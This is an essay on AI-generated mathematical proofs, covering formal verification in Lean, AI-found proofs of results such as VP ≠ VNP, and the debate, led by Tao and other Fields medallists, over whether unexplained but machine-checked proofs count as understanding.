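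Early in his career, Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians left the subject. They told students to avoid it because they thought he was leaving nothing to prove. He believed that plenty of work remained, but he had written his papers in a style that few people could follow. When he moved on to three-dimensional geometry, he spent more time explaining his methods, and others took them up. This is only one man's account of his own career, but it suggests that unexplained proofs can drive people away from a subject even when the proofs come from a human.

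### What a proof checker establishes

In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced that he had put a later, simpler version of the four-colour proof through a *proof checker*, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic from axioms or earlier results. A small part of the program, the kernel, does the final check, so people can inspect that part closely and ignore how the steps were found. Gonthier's work dealt with doubts about whether the computer had made a mistake, but it did not explain why four colours are enough.

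A checker also can't verify that a formal statement means what its readers think it means. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers, such as 11 and 13, differ by 2. Someone might formalise it as the statement that, however large N is, there are two different primes p and q above N such that p − q is between 0 and 2 inclusive. That is correct on paper, but in Lean, a widely used proof checker, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. So 5 − 11 is 0, and the primes 5 and 11 meet the condition. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, but that proof would show only that there are infinitely many primes.

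Bill Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, considers this kind of error more worrying than bugs in Lean itself. To rule it out, people have to read the statement and every definition it uses, and check which axioms the proof assumes. They can skip the rest if they only want to know that the theorem is true.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to how prime numbers are distributed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at ten seconds per line would take about 24 years of full-time work.

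Many AI-found proofs come in two versions, a paper for people and Lean code for the checker. According to Gasarch, Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen argue that the two don't correspond. If the Lean code states the theorem correctly, the theorem is true even if the paper has a gap. But a student who reads the paper to find out why the theorem holds may be studying an argument that the computer never checked.

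### Two proofs in one day

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. OpenAI released another a few hours later. Both come with Lean code.

The conjecture is about two quantities that look almost the same. For a table of numbers with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, they are

$$\text{determinant} = ad - bc, \qquad \text{permanent} = ad + bc$$

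In a larger square table, each product takes one number from every row and every column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the rest. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A shortcut taught at university finds the determinant in a few thousand steps. The fastest known methods for the permanent need roughly twice as many steps for each extra row.

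VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that people can calculate with a *polynomial* number of additions and multiplications, meaning no more than some fixed power of n, such as n³, where n is the size of the problem. It includes the determinant. VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. Anthropic's proof shows that, for large n, the permanent needs at least

$$2^{\,c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

steps, where c is some positive constant. Any fixed power nᵏ equals 2 to the power of k log n (with logarithms to base 2). The exponent in the bound divided by this one is (c/k)(log n)^(1/3), which grows without limit as n grows. The bound therefore overtakes every fixed power eventually, so the permanent isn't in VP. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but enough for the same conclusion.

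Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, with about 73,000 lines of Lean, and lists the model Claude as its only author. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that no human mathematician had gone through the proof when it came out. Within a day, though, experts could outline how it works. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof splits into two cases, one using an argument about the rank of matrices and the other using *diagonalisation*. Diagonalisation is an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. For example, you can write a decimal that isn't on a list by making its first digit differ from the first digit of the first number, its second digit from the second digit of the second number, and so on.

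Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, also identified diagonalisation in both proofs, but introduced his description with "From what little I understand so far". He thought there was probably an explanation of how the arguments got round one of the known obstacles to such proofs, but he couldn't give it yet. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, in its account of 3 December, explained what the theorem means but not how the proofs work.

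An outline is much more than Berliner and Day got when they asked about the chess table. It may also have been more useful to complexity theorists than the answer, which most had expected. They hoped that a proof would provide methods for a harder problem, P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Checking a proof in Lean can't establish whether its methods will help with that problem. Fortnow doesn't think this proof's methods will, because circuits that only add and multiply could be much weaker than ordinary computers.

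Experts had a harder time with the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October. Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had understood almost none of the proofs. One settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on for many years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked OpenAI's Astra model for two basic claims about one part of the construction, and it assembled them from statements scattered throughout the paper. Gasarch reports that Fortnow asked Claude for a better version of the whole proof and got one. So people may be able to use AI to understand proofs as well as to find them.

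Human proofs can be just as baffling. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that his adviser gave him a difficult handwritten manuscript in 1985. He spent many hours on it, until he felt he had checked every step. But when his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, Fortnow had none. He properly understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

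### When is a problem solved?

Tao, who also has a Fields Medal, based *Mathematics in the Age of AI* on a lecture he gave in July 2026. He asks readers to assume that AI will soon do a fair share of mathematical research, whether or not they believe it or like it, and to consider what mathematicians would then want. He begins with a simple goal and extends it four times:

| Goal | What could still be missing |
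|---|---|
| Solve as many open problems as possible | Many of the solutions may be wrong |
| Also verify the solutions | Perhaps nobody understands them |
| Also explain them clearly | Other mathematicians may not absorb them or use them |
| Also have the community digest and accept them | They may not yet be part of the standard theory |
| Also build them into the definitive theory of the field | |

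The goals correspond to five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting it accepted, and what Tao calls *canonicalisation*. In the last stage, mathematicians state the result in its natural generality, find the right proof to replace the first one, and connect it to related results. Fortnow gives the PCP theorem as an example from his own field. He gave up on fully understanding the original proof, but Irit Dinur later found a much better one.

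Tao thinks AI will get better at explaining, but he warns that an explanation can be too smooth. When people write up a proof, they tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apology to the reader, and these show others where to slow down. As a young man, Tao covered a paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through that paper and others like it.

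He also expects the later stages to fall behind. Suppose that each month AI systems prove 100 theorems in some field and computers check them all, but people write clear explanations of only 30 and digest only five. After a year, the field has 840 checked proofs without a clear explanation, and another 300 with an explanation that nobody has digested. If the systems then double their output, the field gains 2,040 more unexplained proofs the following year, but people still digest only 60 theorems.

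Tao proposes that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. In his view, a proof that no human can explain properly "should be viewed as incomplete, even if it has been formally verified".

"Incomplete" seems the right word, rather than "unsolved", because nobody should now spend ten years trying to prove that VP equals VNP. If a problem counted as solved only after the fifth stage, mathematicians would have to call many results in their own journals unsolved. The stages are more useful as a record of how much work remains. Tao's rule for publication could delay results that other people need, but a public registry of formally checked proofs, which he lists among the projects he finds promising, could let them use those results before a journal publishes them.

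### The Fields medallists' argument

In September 2026 Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal released a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insights and methods.
2. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas until, ideally, students could learn them from a textbook.
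3. Solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the main goal, which is conceptual understanding.
4. AI companies solve problems as a benchmark, and often announce the results without a proper write-up, a clear account of the new methods or credit to earlier work.
5. Ideas from AI will never fully become part of mathematics unless willing mathematicians develop them.
6. So the companies' push to solve famous problems is harming mathematics.

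Moshkovitz's struggle a month later fits the fourth premise well. But the conclusion needs more support, because an unexplained proof doesn't take away understanding people already have. According to the declaration, mass-producing solutions could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. Thurston's experience with foliations shows how that might happen, if students avoid a subject because they think a machine will finish it. But solutions can also attract people, as in the race to understand the October proofs that Aaronson described. It is too early to know which effect will be stronger.

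Some critics accept the goal but doubt that mathematicians have pursued it. Lior Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, argues that the profession has not cared for its students and ideas as well as the goal requires. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that departments count papers and citations. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. The third premise could still be true, since people can fail to pursue a goal they have, but these criticisms suggest that mathematicians could fix part of the problem themselves. Grant Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate*, proposes giving original explanations the kind of academic credit that new proofs have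 received.

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, rejects the third premise as a description of all mathematicians. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he describes a spectrum from people who solve problems in order to understand mathematics to people who want to understand mathematics in order to solve problems. He thinks it has been good to have both kinds, and he didn't want to tell a large share of his colleagues, or himself, that they had the wrong temperament. He also worries that the community will split into bitter camps. He agrees with much of the letter, including that mathematics faces a crisis.

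Gowers does agree that people learn from working on a problem even if they fail. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by looking at the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the gaps between those are always 6. He found that for any power, taking the gaps repeatedly eventually gives a constant. This didn't help him prove the theorem, but when he later learned about such sequences at school, he understood them much better for having discovered them himself.

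His spectrum also makes it less obvious what a problem-solver loses when an AI solves the problem. An AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would satisfy her if she wanted to know whether it was true. But if she wanted to solve it herself, she would have lost her chance to be first, and even a perfectly clear explanation of the proof wouldn't restore it.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But in his response, which Proofs and Prompts published alongside Doğan's, he argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbols, and later to computer-assisted proofs. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems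 they haven't fully understood. Nguyen sees machine-made proofs as the next step in this history.

Nguyen is right that no single person has to understand everything. But when a mathematician relies on a theorem she doesn't understand, she can usually find someone who does. In the classification, different people understood different parts. A proof that nobody understands at all is a more extreme case, and the history Nguyen describes doesn't show that mathematicians should be content with it.

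Nguyen also compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which was once a great scientific challenge and is now done by a satellite receiver. Few people miss the old skill, because sailors wanted to know their position and the receiver gives it to them. But if mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, Lean's confirmation that a proof is correct doesn't give them that explanation.

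### What understanding adds to a true answer

Why should anyone care so much about the reasons for a theorem that is certainly true? Plato raised a similar puzzle about the road to Larissa. A traveller who has guessed the way correctly gets there just as surely as one who knows it, so why is knowledge better?

Jonathan Kvanvig argued in 2003 that knowledge may not be worth more than its parts, such as true belief. He thinks understanding is worth more, because someone who understands a subject grasps how pieces of information about it fit together, and she could know each piece without grasping that.

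For example, someone who knows only that four colours are enough for any flat map can't say how many are enough on the surface of a doughnut. If she also understands Kempe's idea, she can start to work it out once she learns that every map on a doughnut contains a country with at most six neighbours. She takes that country out and colours the rest with seven colours. Its neighbours use at most six of them, which leaves at least one for the country she took out, so seven colours are always enough.

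Duncan Pritchard gives a different reason. He thinks understanding is valuable in itself because it is an achievement, a success that a person owes largely to her own abilities. Knowledge need not be an achievement, since a visitor who asks a stranger for directions may learn the way with hardly any effort, and most of the credit belongs to the stranger. But to understand why a theorem is true, a person has to see for herself how the parts of the proof fit together, even if someone else wrote it.

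People don't have to find a proof themselves to understand it. Most mathematicians understand thousands of theorems that other people discovered, and someone who works through Claude's proof until she can explain it has achieved as much as if Valiant had written it. Gowers's story suggests that discovering an idea can deepen a person's understanding of it, but he could presumably have learned the same thing from a good teacher. If Pritchard is right, though, nobody can have a machine understand a proof for them.

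Pritchard's view has trouble with easy cases. When the colleague says "traffic", you understand at once why she is late, which is not much of an achievement. He can answer that even this takes skills you learned long ago. But if AI explanations become so good that difficult proofs seem obvious, it would be odd to think less of the understanding because it came easily. Kvanvig's account avoids this problem, since a reader can grasp the connections whether or not she struggled.

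Understanding has also helped mathematicians prove the next theorem, but this reason for wanting it may be getting weaker. An AI system could take a technique from the VP ≠ VNP proof and apply it to another problem without any person understanding either. People would still have reason to want understanding for its own sake, and they would need some to decide which questions are worth asking.

### Theorems that people only need to be true

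Understanding is the whole aim of some mathematical work. A student who hands in an AI system's flawless homework has failed the task, because her teacher already knew the answers and set the work so that she would understand them. Tao makes the same point about training mathematicians, and it also applies to the architecture student with her evolved floor plans.

For other people, the truth of a theorem is all that matters. A railway wants to be sure that its signalling program will never let two trains into the same section of track. An AI system could write the program together with a proof that this can't happen, and Lean could check the proof. Nobody at the railway would need to know why the proof works, as with the certificate for the 85,900-city tour. If the engineers changed the track, they could ask for a new program and a new proof.

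A mathematician might study the same proof for its new technique and consider it unfinished until somebody could explain it, even though the railway could already use it.

The engineers would still have to read the theorem's statement. If its definitions treated each train as a single point, the theorem could be true and correctly proved, but the program could let a second train into a section while the last carriages of the first were still in it. An engineer who read the definition of "train" would quickly see the problem, even if she understood none of the proof.
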